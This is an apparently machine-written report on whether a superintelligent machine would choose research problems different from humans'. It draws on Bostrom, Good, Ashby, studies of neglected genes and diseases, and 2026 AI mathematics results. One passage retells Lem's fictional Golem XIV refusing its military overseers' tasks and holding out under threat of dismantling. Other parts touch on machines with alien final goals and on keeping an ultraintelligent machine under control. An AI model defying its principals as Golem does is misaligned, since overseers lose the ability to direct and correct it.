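# Whether a future machine intelligence would work on different problems than humans do

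## What the question asks

A machine intelligence is an artificial system that can take on and solve problems in many fields, unlike an ordinary program, which does one job. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most writing on such systems is about how capable they could become and whether people could control them. Less has been written about their research agenda, meaning the set of questions an agent or community works on and the order in which it takes them up. Human science has such an agenda, although no one ever drew it up as a single list. This report asks whether an advanced machine would work through roughly the same agenda, or would have other priorities and perhaps study problems that people have no time for or cannot grasp.

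Suppose a machine intelligence has a year of computing time and no orders about how to use it. It could run a trial of a new drug for pancreatic cancer, with a hospital ready to enrol the patients. Or it could work on a problem in number theory, the study of whole numbers, such as whether a particular equation has any solutions. Only a few dozen specialists have heard of the problem, and it has no known use. Nearly everyone would want the machine to run the trial, probably including most of those specialists, yet they spend their own working days on the equation. They do so because they are good at number theory, are paid to do it and enjoy it, and they can do this without thinking that cancer matters less. Asking what they "prioritise" therefore combines several questions, and the same is true when we ask it of a machine.

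### Three meanings of "prioritise"

Philosophers who write about AI divide an agent's goals into two sorts. A final goal is one the agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses filling in a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Nobody has a drive to do it, but it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else a person wants.

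When people ask what a machine would prioritise, they may mean what it values for its own sake, what it studies as a means to something else, or what somebody has told it to study. These can differ, as in the case of one of Bostrom's imaginary machines, whose sole fundamental goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi, indefinitely. Suppose a hospital employs this machine and orders it to run a cancer trial. The machine runs the trial well, because the hospital pays for its electricity and would switch it off if it did not work. In its spare hours it studies chip design, because better chips will calculate more digits. It has the same assigned priorities as its colleagues on the ward. What it studies as a means overlaps only partly with what humans study, since human engineers work on chips too but hospital staff seldom do. It does not share its colleagues' values, because none of them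 values calculating pi above everything else.

A machine with humane values can also work on problems that seem unrelated to them. Suppose its one final goal is to rid the world of cancer. If it calculated that a technique for solving an equation in number theory would later save it several years of work on drug design, it would set aside a drug trial to work on the equation, and onlookers would think it had lost interest in the patients. A list of the topics a machine has worked on is therefore poor evidence of its goals.

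None of this requires that the machine feel anything. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. It is harder to say whether a real machine would have final goals clear enough to list. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, remarks that Bostrom never seems to define a final goal in his later book *Superintelligence*, and that he supposes only that someone *could* program a machine with final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else. A machine might instead have a mix of half-formed aims, as people do. There may then be no clear answer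 to what it values, even when anyone can see what it studies.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, deals with the gap between what people tell a machine to do and what it values. Bostrom points out that if designers could reliably set a machine's goals, they could predict before it existed that it would pursue those goals. Such a machine would have its owners' agenda, though it might pursue it by surprising means. Good's 1962 essay mostly assumes this arrangement. People give the machines the most difficult problems of science, medicine makes "giant strides every month", and human scientists perhaps play a smaller part, but the problems are still the ones humans already had. Good mentions motives only when the machines go on to offer political and economic advice, which he thought they could usefully do if they were properly "motivated".

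### Problems without takers and problems out of reach

A machine might also turn to problems that hardly anyone works on now, which people leave alone for two different reasons. A problem is attention-limited if humans could solve it but have not had the time, money or interest to study it. For example, two botanists with a boat could survey all the mosses on a small uninhabited island in a summer. If no such survey exists, the likely reason is that nobody has arranged one.

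A capacity-limited problem exceeds what human minds can hold, search or understand. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out to show how people could build a machine for such problems. His worked example, from economics, was to find a way to organise a society so that it stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. These conditions are easy to write down, but it is hard to find, among all the possible arrangements of a society, one that meets them and goes on meeting them.

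Ashby held that candidate answers are easy to generate and that intelligence consists of choosing among them. His example was a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. With 50 possible symbols for each place, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, so 73 binary digits are enough to identify the equation. He calculated that, under a suitable code, the colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce those 73 digits more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also produce the digits for the false equations of the same length.

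Ashby's remedy was a machine that does the choosing. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a selection of one bit. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby argued that a designer with modest powers of selection can likewise start a machine with much greater ones. His own device, the Homeostat, searched about 300,000 random combinations of settings until four needles came to rest at their central positions, and he had not foreseen which combinations would work.

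Ashby also cited intelligence tests, which find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, as evidence that human intellect has a ceiling. That evidence is weak because IQ scores rank people against one another, so few people would score at the top whatever human minds can or cannot do. His argument from the size of the search is better, though it makes part of the distinction a matter of degree. A search that would take one clerk ten thousand years is out of reach for that clerk, but a government with ten thousand clerks could finish it in about a year, although extra clerks do not help when the obstacle is understanding.

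The limits may sometimes favour people. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay suggests that human scientists might have an advantage over a machine in some very hard fields, because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. (The editor had psychical research in mind.)

The equation in the opening example could belong to either kind, and nobody could be sure which before trying. If a good graduate student could settle it in six months, then a machine that settles it has made a choice that people could have made. If the shortest proof is too long and tangled for any person to follow, people never had that choice. Ashby's machine does not choose its problems. Ashby separates the designers' problem, which is to build the machine, from the machine's own problem, which is "the one we want it to solve".

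### Good's last invention and Lem's Golem

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good did not claim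 that the machine would lose interest in human problems or prefer others. He would not even guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design their successors. His argument does imply, though he did not say so, that once people no longer need to invent, whoever or whatever chooses the machine's problems will determine what is discovered next.

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to nonexistent works, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a machine that prefers different problems than humans do. The longest piece, "Golem XIV", presents the lectures of a military supercomputer. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the whole in 1981. In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on machine strategists. When Golem XIV meets the new annual plans for nuclear attack, it announces its "total disinterest" in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine and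 in America's position in the world, and it does not relent when threatened with dismantling. Another machine, built for the Army, tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones (problems about what exists). The Pentagon hands Golem over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The staff there settle the theme of each session with the machine weeks ahead, according to the visitors' instructions on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page. The scientist who narrates reports that almost all human motives are alien to Golem and that it has no interest in applied science or in power. The one trait it shares with people is a cool and purely intellectual curiosity. The staff disagree about whether that curiosity extends to people. One colleague thinks that Golem can learn nothing essential from them, while the narrator thinks that it studies the species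 and ignores the individuals.

Lem's story is not evidence of what machines would do, and Golem is not simply a mouthpiece for Lem. In a comment on his official site, Lem wrote that he wanted Golem to ponder topics slightly beyond the boundary of human thought. Many of its views on the accidental origin of humans were exaggerated versions of his own, but he rejected its verdict that human emotion is redundant. An expert witness in the story does claim that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. On that view, a mind that becomes clever enough drops its makers' concerns. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this need not happen, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, a strategist as brilliant as Golem could go on caring about Pentagon doctrine forever.

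### The causes to separate

A machine's priorities could differ from people's because its abilities differ, because its goals differ, or because it has another kind of curiosity, or none. Lem's Golem differs from people in all three ways, so a reader cannot tell which difference turned it away from war planning. Of the three, ability comes first here because it requires the least speculation. Even a machine with wholly human values would rank problems differently if some of them were much easier for it than for people. Goals come next, and curiosity comes last because it is unclear whether a machine would be curious except as a means to some goal. Each comparison needs a human baseline, so the report begins with the problems people leave unstudied and their reasons for doing so.

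## Which problems humans leave unstudied, and why

The research agenda of human science results from many separate decisions by scientists, students, funders and companies, most of whom see only a small part of it. Biology and medicine are good fields for examining the result, because researchers can list the candidate subjects in advance. Geneticists have a catalogue of human genes, and health statisticians have a catalogue of diseases with an estimate of the harm each one does. Counting the papers on each item shows which ones scientists pass over.

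### Genes that few people study

The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for proteins. Half of the publications on these genes concern only 5% of them. To find out why, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues combined data from 36 sources in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018). They gathered 430 chemical, physical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product various tissues contain, and had complete records for 12,948 genes. They then trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on each of the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the genes perfectly. Using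 only 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61.

Biologists had already suspected that all 15 features affect how easily they can study a gene with traditional methods. Several measure how abundant the gene's products are, and abundant proteins are easier to work on. History also matters, as the 16% of genes reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the 2015 literature. In families of closely related genes, the gene numbered first (AKT1, say) tends to have more papers than the second. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on the corresponding genes in laboratory organisms such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

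Information about a gene's role in disease adds surprisingly little to predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spends on it. The features, together with the dates when biologists first described the corresponding animal genes, predicted this spending with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 items of information about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73. The disease links alone gave a correlation of 0.43, and even that may overstate their influence on spending, because biologists find more disease links for the genes they study most.

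Attention follows importance to some degree. The most studied genes are three to five times more likely than the least studied to be ones that people can hardly do without, or that genome-wide studies have linked to a human trait. But they get 13 times as much attention, which is much more than the difference in importance would explain.

An earlier paper, *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, reported that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature, and asked whether the cause was the social patterns of research or unusual biology. Biology seems to have caused the neglect at first, and habit to have sustained it. Some genes were hard to study with older methods, so biologists built up reagents, animal strains and expertise around others. Many of those hard-to-study genes are now easier to work with. No full publication had dealt with 27% of the genes, but for 83% of these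 Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could start an experiment. They estimate that studying all genes sufficiently will take at least five more decades if present trends continue.

Newer laboratory methods measure thousands of genes at once, without favouring well-known ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that little-known genes often turn up among the hits, but that scientists shift their focus to familiar genes when they summarise and write up their findings, and later studies keep that focus. Difficulty detecting the little-known genes can hardly explain this shift, because the experiments have already detected them.

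### Papers and disease burden

Researchers usually measure the harm a disease does in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of life people lose to illness, disability and early death. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used a language model, with checks by physicians, to match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 categories of disease. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the papers than of the DALYs, while cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections, and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share.

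The team tracked the mismatch over time with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every disease has the same share of papers as of DALYs and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, almost entirely because the burden of infections and other regionally concentrated diseases fell, while the distribution of papers barely changed. When the team held the research shares at their 1999 values and let only the disease burden change, the divergence followed almost the same curve as it had in reality. When they held the burden fixed and let the research change, the divergence did not fall at all. The results were the same when they allowed research up to ten years to respond to changes in burden.

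Some problems go unstudied partly because of where researchers live. According to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, high-income countries have 16% of the world's population and 10% of its disease burden but produce close to 80% of its publications. Diseases that mainly affect research-intensive regions also tend to have more papers than their burden would suggest.

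Schmallenbach and colleagues cite two standard explanations for the lack of movement. Scientists are reluctant to abandon a programme they have built up, and their long training in one specialty makes it hard to move even if they want to. COVID-19 fits neither explanation well. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, went from 3% of disease papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, as the category's share of the disease burden rose from about 8% to 16%. Evidently many scientists can change subject within months if there is money for it and everyone agrees that the matter is urgent, two conditions that the other diseases on the list have seldom met together.

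### Safe experiments

Scientists also have careers to look after, and some experiments advance a career more reliably than others. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) treats scientific knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. The nodes are molecules, and two molecules are linked if they appear in the same article or patent. An experiment can revisit a known link, add a link between nearby molecules, or connect two molecules from distant parts of the network.

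Rzhetsky and colleagues analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years and found that scientists mostly explored links around central, well-known molecules. They then ran thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer and measured how many experiments each needed to uncover the network of links between molecules. Staying close to what is known works well in a new field, because many nearby experiments succeed. In a mature field, most nearby links are already known, so it is more efficient to take more risk and look further away. Real fields instead grow more conservative with age, according to the university's account of the work, UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015).

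In a companion paper covered by the same account, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat known relationships than to publish new links between chemicals. The proportion stayed stable over 25 years, although the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links earned more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more, and the extra reward did not make up for the extra risk. A young researcher who must publish often will therefore prefer the incremental experiment. Winners of the Nobel and other major prizes introduced new molecules and relationships much more often.

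The network records what scientists did, but not why. They might also stay near known molecules because they have the equipment to study them or expect them to matter. The network also doesn't account for the value of checking earlier results. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) cite attempts to reproduce preclinical biomedical findings, only 10% to 25% of which succeeded. With rates that low, retesting a reported link is sometimes the best way to learn whether it exists. But Duede and Evans add that repeating a study is less informative when the people doing it share methods, data and assumptions with the original team, as scientists who work on the same popular problem usually do.

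There is also evidence that a field's social structure can keep approaches out. When an eminent life scientist dies early, long-time collaborators contribute less to the field and outsiders contribute notably more. The outsiders tend to use different approaches, and their papers receive a disproportionate number of citations. The death does not make their problems any easier, so something other than difficulty seems to have held them back. Scientists still need some agreement on problems and methods to be able to judge one another's work.

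### The climb to the frontier

Before anyone can add to a field, they must learn what it already contains. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. A firm can hand its machines to the next generation without much trouble, but each new scientist has to learn the subject again, at a limited rate and in a limited lifetime. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, built a model in which all knowledge lies around a circle and an innovator learns one arc of it. The cost of the education is

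E = (b × D)^ε

where b is the breadth of the arc, D is the depth of knowledge at the time, and ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises with the amount learned. If the depth doubles, an innovator must either pay for more education or learn an arc half as wide. People with narrower arcs can carry out fewer of their ideas alone, so they need teams.

Jones tested the model on US patent records, for which he collected the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first innovation rose by 0.6 years per decade, team size by 17% per decade, and a measure of specialisation by 6% per decade. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent rested on more prior knowledge. Among Nobel laureates and great inventors, the average age at the time of the achievement rose by six years over the twentieth century. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a summary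 of Jones's related work, reports that 42% of the innovations came when their creators were in their thirties and 40% when they were in their forties.

As a result, researchers are less likely to study questions that fall between specialties. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, whose inventors, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, worked out an architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history he quotes, probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how to do the next step, and he joined the project. Projects that lack the person they need leave little trace, so nobody knows how many there have been. Jones allows that the burden of knowledge could also fall if a new theory replaces many older ones or makes them simpler to learn.

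If researchers must learn more and specialise more to make the next advance, each advance should take more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) defined research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the number of researchers who produce it. The density of transistors on computer chips has steadily doubled about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to sustain this was more than 18 times larger at the time of the study than in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold and partly because growth slowed.

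Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Economists who count something else get a different answer. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input is increasing, but that firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Patents don't all represent the same amount of discovery, though, and firms may be filing more of them for smaller steps. The fall in growth per researcher is well supported, but it is less clear that good questions are running out.

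Chip research also shows that rising costs alone are not enough to make people abandon a subject. The industry kept adding researchers because income from denser chips paid for them. A subject without such income would probably have stalled at a small fraction of that effort, and its remaining questions would now count as attention-limited.

### Mysteries and cognitive closure

More people, money or time could in principle remove the obstacles described so far. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that some questions face another kind of obstacle, the structure of the human mind. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he divided open questions into problems, which seem to be within reach of approaches and concepts that people understand moderately well, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first posed. He reasoned that the mind is a biological organ like any other, and that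 the structure that makes it good at some tasks must make it bad at others. Children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence because their minds are prepared for languages of a certain form, and the same preparation would make them poor at learning a system of a very different form. He often gave the example of a rat that can learn many mazes but never one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Chomsky saw no reason to think that humans lack similar limits, and suggested that people might be unable to understand how they freely choose what to say and do.

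In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not with the brain as a physical object, and the senses show us the brain only as matter in space, however closely we look. He argued that we cannot infer the property either, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we perceive are of the same general sort as the concepts we use to describe it. He thought that the property exists and is natural, and that a mind of another kind might find it easy to understand.

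The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey is not puzzled by electrons because it cannot even ask about them, whereas humans can state the mind–body problem at length. Language also lets people build an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary, and the answers to their questions may be among those sentences. A defender of McGinn can reply that someone may parse a sentence without understanding the theory it belongs to, as when a beginner reads the last chapter of an advanced textbook.

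Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry took up that reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), separating whether people can arrive at a true theory by any available means from whether they will ever find it intuitive. Nobody can picture the world that quantum mechanics describes, but physicists can use its equations to predict experiments correctly. They could not do this with their brains alone. Writing preserves intermediate steps that people would forget, mathematical notation lets them manipulate things they cannot imagine, and computers carry out steps that nobody has the patience or lifespan for. The limits of the unaided mind are therefore a poor guide to what people with tools can find out.

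Computers make it harder to say what counts as understanding. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Their programs showed that the colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof filled 200 terabytes. Other programs can check it, so mathematicians know the answer, which is enough for anyone who only wants to use the result. But no person can read the proof, and it gives no memorable reason why the colouring fails at 7,825, so it does little to help somebody who wants to understand the result.

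Closure is difficult to test because a question that humans can never answer looks just like one they have not answered yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about 25 years chemists were determining it from starlight. Comte's obstacle was a lack of evidence rather than the lack of concepts that McGinn describes, so the example does not refute McGinn, but it is a reason to be wary of confident lists of questions humans can never answer. There is a good case that finite brains have some limits, but a much weaker one that any particular famous question lies beyond them.

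### Whether neglect is a missed opportunity

Not every gap in the literature is a missed discovery. Nobody has counted the commas in the 1954 Amsterdam telephone directory, and science has lost nothing as a result. The unsurveyed mosses on a small island may be a similar case, though a botanist might disagree. A neglected question is an opportunity only if another year of work on it would achieve more than another year on what people study now, and counting papers cannot establish that.

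The burden of a disease does not show how much further research on it would achieve. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* (Schmallenbach et al.) covers 64,671 articles on five eye conditions. Cataract and refractive disorders (the kind that glasses correct) made up 90.1% of the burden but only 53.0% of the publications, while glaucoma had 5.2% of the burden and 30.6% of the publications. Cataract and refractive disorders look badly neglected by this measure, though surgeons already know how to replace a clouded lens and opticians know how to make glasses. Much of the remaining burden falls on people who cannot get either, and another paper on lenses will do little for them. Glaucoma destroys the optic nerve, and no existing treatment restores the lost sight, so new knowledge may be worth more there. Schmallenbach and colleagues acknowledge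 that their comparison rests on a normative principle, that research should be distributed in proportion to burden. This is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but it does not estimate the benefit of another study.

Some neglected approaches were also not yet practical. Duede and Evans recall that for decades AI researchers favoured programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and that this approach's early successes in chess and theorem-proving drew interest and funding away from neural networks. But the computers of the time had too little power, storage and data for neural networks to do much. More attention would presumably have produced some of the later results sooner, but probably by fewer decades than the neglect lasted.

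The genes make a better case for missed opportunities, because there is evidence of their importance besides the number of papers about them. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and it often turned up in experiments that compare gene activity. Nobody followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote, when experiments showed that it helps regulate the junctions that hold the cells of tissue linings together. The same team warn that simply studying little-studied genes might not be very informative and could put junior scientists' careers at risk. Highly studied genes more often have a strong effect when silenced, but many unstudied genes do too. A neglected gene picked at random is therefore probably a worse choice than a famous gene, but one picked because of independent evidence may be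 a much better choice.

Problems can also go unstudied for reasons that have little to do with their value. The people who would benefit may be unable to pay for the research, as with many diseases of poor countries and many rare diseases. Scientists may also miss a valuable question because nobody has the right combination of training to think of it, and some researchers now build AI methods to look for such ideas.

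The value of an answer can be hard to predict. Geneticists cloned the human gene HSP70 early on. It switches on when cells overheat, which sounds like a minor curiosity. Its wider importance became clear only after basic research outside medicine showed that it belongs to a network that keeps a cell's proteins in working order. Failure of this network is a feature of ageing and underlies several diseases. Before that research, someone ranking genes by expected medical benefit would have had little reason to put HSP70 near the top.

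## How different abilities would change priorities even with human values

People leave many problems alone because the work would take too much time, effort or money. A machine could agree with people about how much every answer is worth and still need different amounts of these to do the same work. It would then rank the problems differently.

### Priority as a ratio

A simple way to rank problems is to divide the likely gain from an attempt by what the attempt uses up:

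priority = (value × chance of success) / cost

The two problems in this example and their numbers are invented. Problem A is a drug trial. Its answer has a value of 100, and its chance of success is 0.5. It takes 1 unit of thought and 9 units of experiment, so its priority is 100 × 0.5 / 10 = 5. Problem B is a question in pure theory. Its answer has a value of 40, and its chance of success is 0.2. It takes 40 units of thought and no experiments, so its priority is 40 × 0.2 / 40 = 0.2. Anyone who ranks problems by this formula will work on A.

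Now suppose that thought requires a hundredth of the resources it did before and nothing else changes. A requires 0.01 + 9 = 9.01 units and scores about 5.5, while B requires 0.4 units and scores 20. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. The two score equally when thought requires about 1/28 of the original resources. However few resources thought requires, A can never score more than about 5.6, because a trial still needs patients and time.

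The formula treats thought and experiment as if they drew on the same limited resource, but a machine with spare computing power would not have to give up A to work on B. It could run the trial as fast as the hospital enrolled patients and spend the rest of its time on theory. To an onlooker, it would seem to work almost entirely on theory, even though it had never neglected the trial.

Ability can also change the chance of success, which matters most for capacity-limited problems. People have no reason to work on a question they have no chance of answering, however little effort it takes, but a machine with a small chance has some reason to try. People already have a fair chance of solving an attention-limited problem, so a machine can give it higher priority just because thinking takes the machine fewer resources.

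### Copies, attention and breadth

In Jones's model of the burden of knowledge, every new innovator has to be educated. A developer trains a machine once, and each further copy costs only the computing power it runs on. This makes it more worthwhile to try approaches that will probably fail. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model share their training and probably their blind spots. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao predicted that cheap attempts would have a large effect on mathematics, with AI systems soon sweeping through the literature and settling thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous.

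A machine that could attend to one problem for a long time would be more inclined to take on problems that yield nothing publishable partway through, because it has no career to protect. It could also keep track of arguments that few people would have the patience to write down, let alone check.

A machine expert in every field would give questions that fall between fields a higher priority than a specialist does. It would not have needed to find Federico Faggin, a chip designer, to finish Intel's first microprocessor, because it would already have had his expertise.

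### Obscure and famous Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. Some have had decades of expert attention and others hardly any, so AI's results on them give some idea of what it can do with both hard and neglected problems.

In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) then reported a test of Google's model on 700 problems marked as open, 13 of which were settled.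 The model settled eight by searching widely enough to find an earlier solution in the literature, and it produced apparently new solutions to the other five. The paper concludes that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, which makes them attention-limited.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Neglect does not explain this result, because many mathematicians had thought about the conjecture. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that a week later human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

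### Who chose OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Mathematics is a good test of the example because it resembles problem B. A mathematician needs no patients and very little equipment, so nearly all the expense is in the thinking, which became much cheaper during 2026. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on long-standing problems, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a post that month that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

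According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training another internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and is, roughly, to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI claims that it need not, because a vortex can intensify until the equations break down. Thousands of copies of the model worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

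Rivalry had a good deal to do with the choice of that problem. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set the model to work on the prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that its competitor Anthropic had already solved at least one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of their research spread, and of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work.

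On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a publicly available model. OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of the results but made exceptions for a few, including one on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The release also contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of efficient computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

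People chose the problems that OpenAI's unreleased model worked on. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, widening its tests because the existing benchmarks had become too easy for the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Employees then picked out the results that seemed especially important to them, as Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) describes. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open", according to a line quoted in the newsletter thezvi (2026).

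Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model may have posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

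Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the model's chance of success from these figures. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but a family may hold several results, and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. OpenAI says the model failed on thousands of problems but has not named them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that it should publish those too. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem have become easy and which are as hard as before.

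The October results are better evidence about short attempts than about long attention, since three hours of computing is not much for a problem that has been open for decades. They also show that OpenAI could try thousands of problems first and decide afterwards which answers were worth anyone's time, whereas a person who needs years for one attempt has to choose carefully beforehand. The formula does not account for this difference.

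### Errors and formal proofs

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In October, 127 of the solved problems had one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, Infobae put the share at about 42% of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked.

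OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says it found the error in its own audit, in a statement relayed by Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

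A proof that passes in Lean is very probably a correct proof of the theorem as written in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the intended theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. If so, readers of the paper have been studying an argument that Lean never checked.

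Outsiders cannot check some claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Proving this is part of another of the million-dollar problems. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### What became scarce

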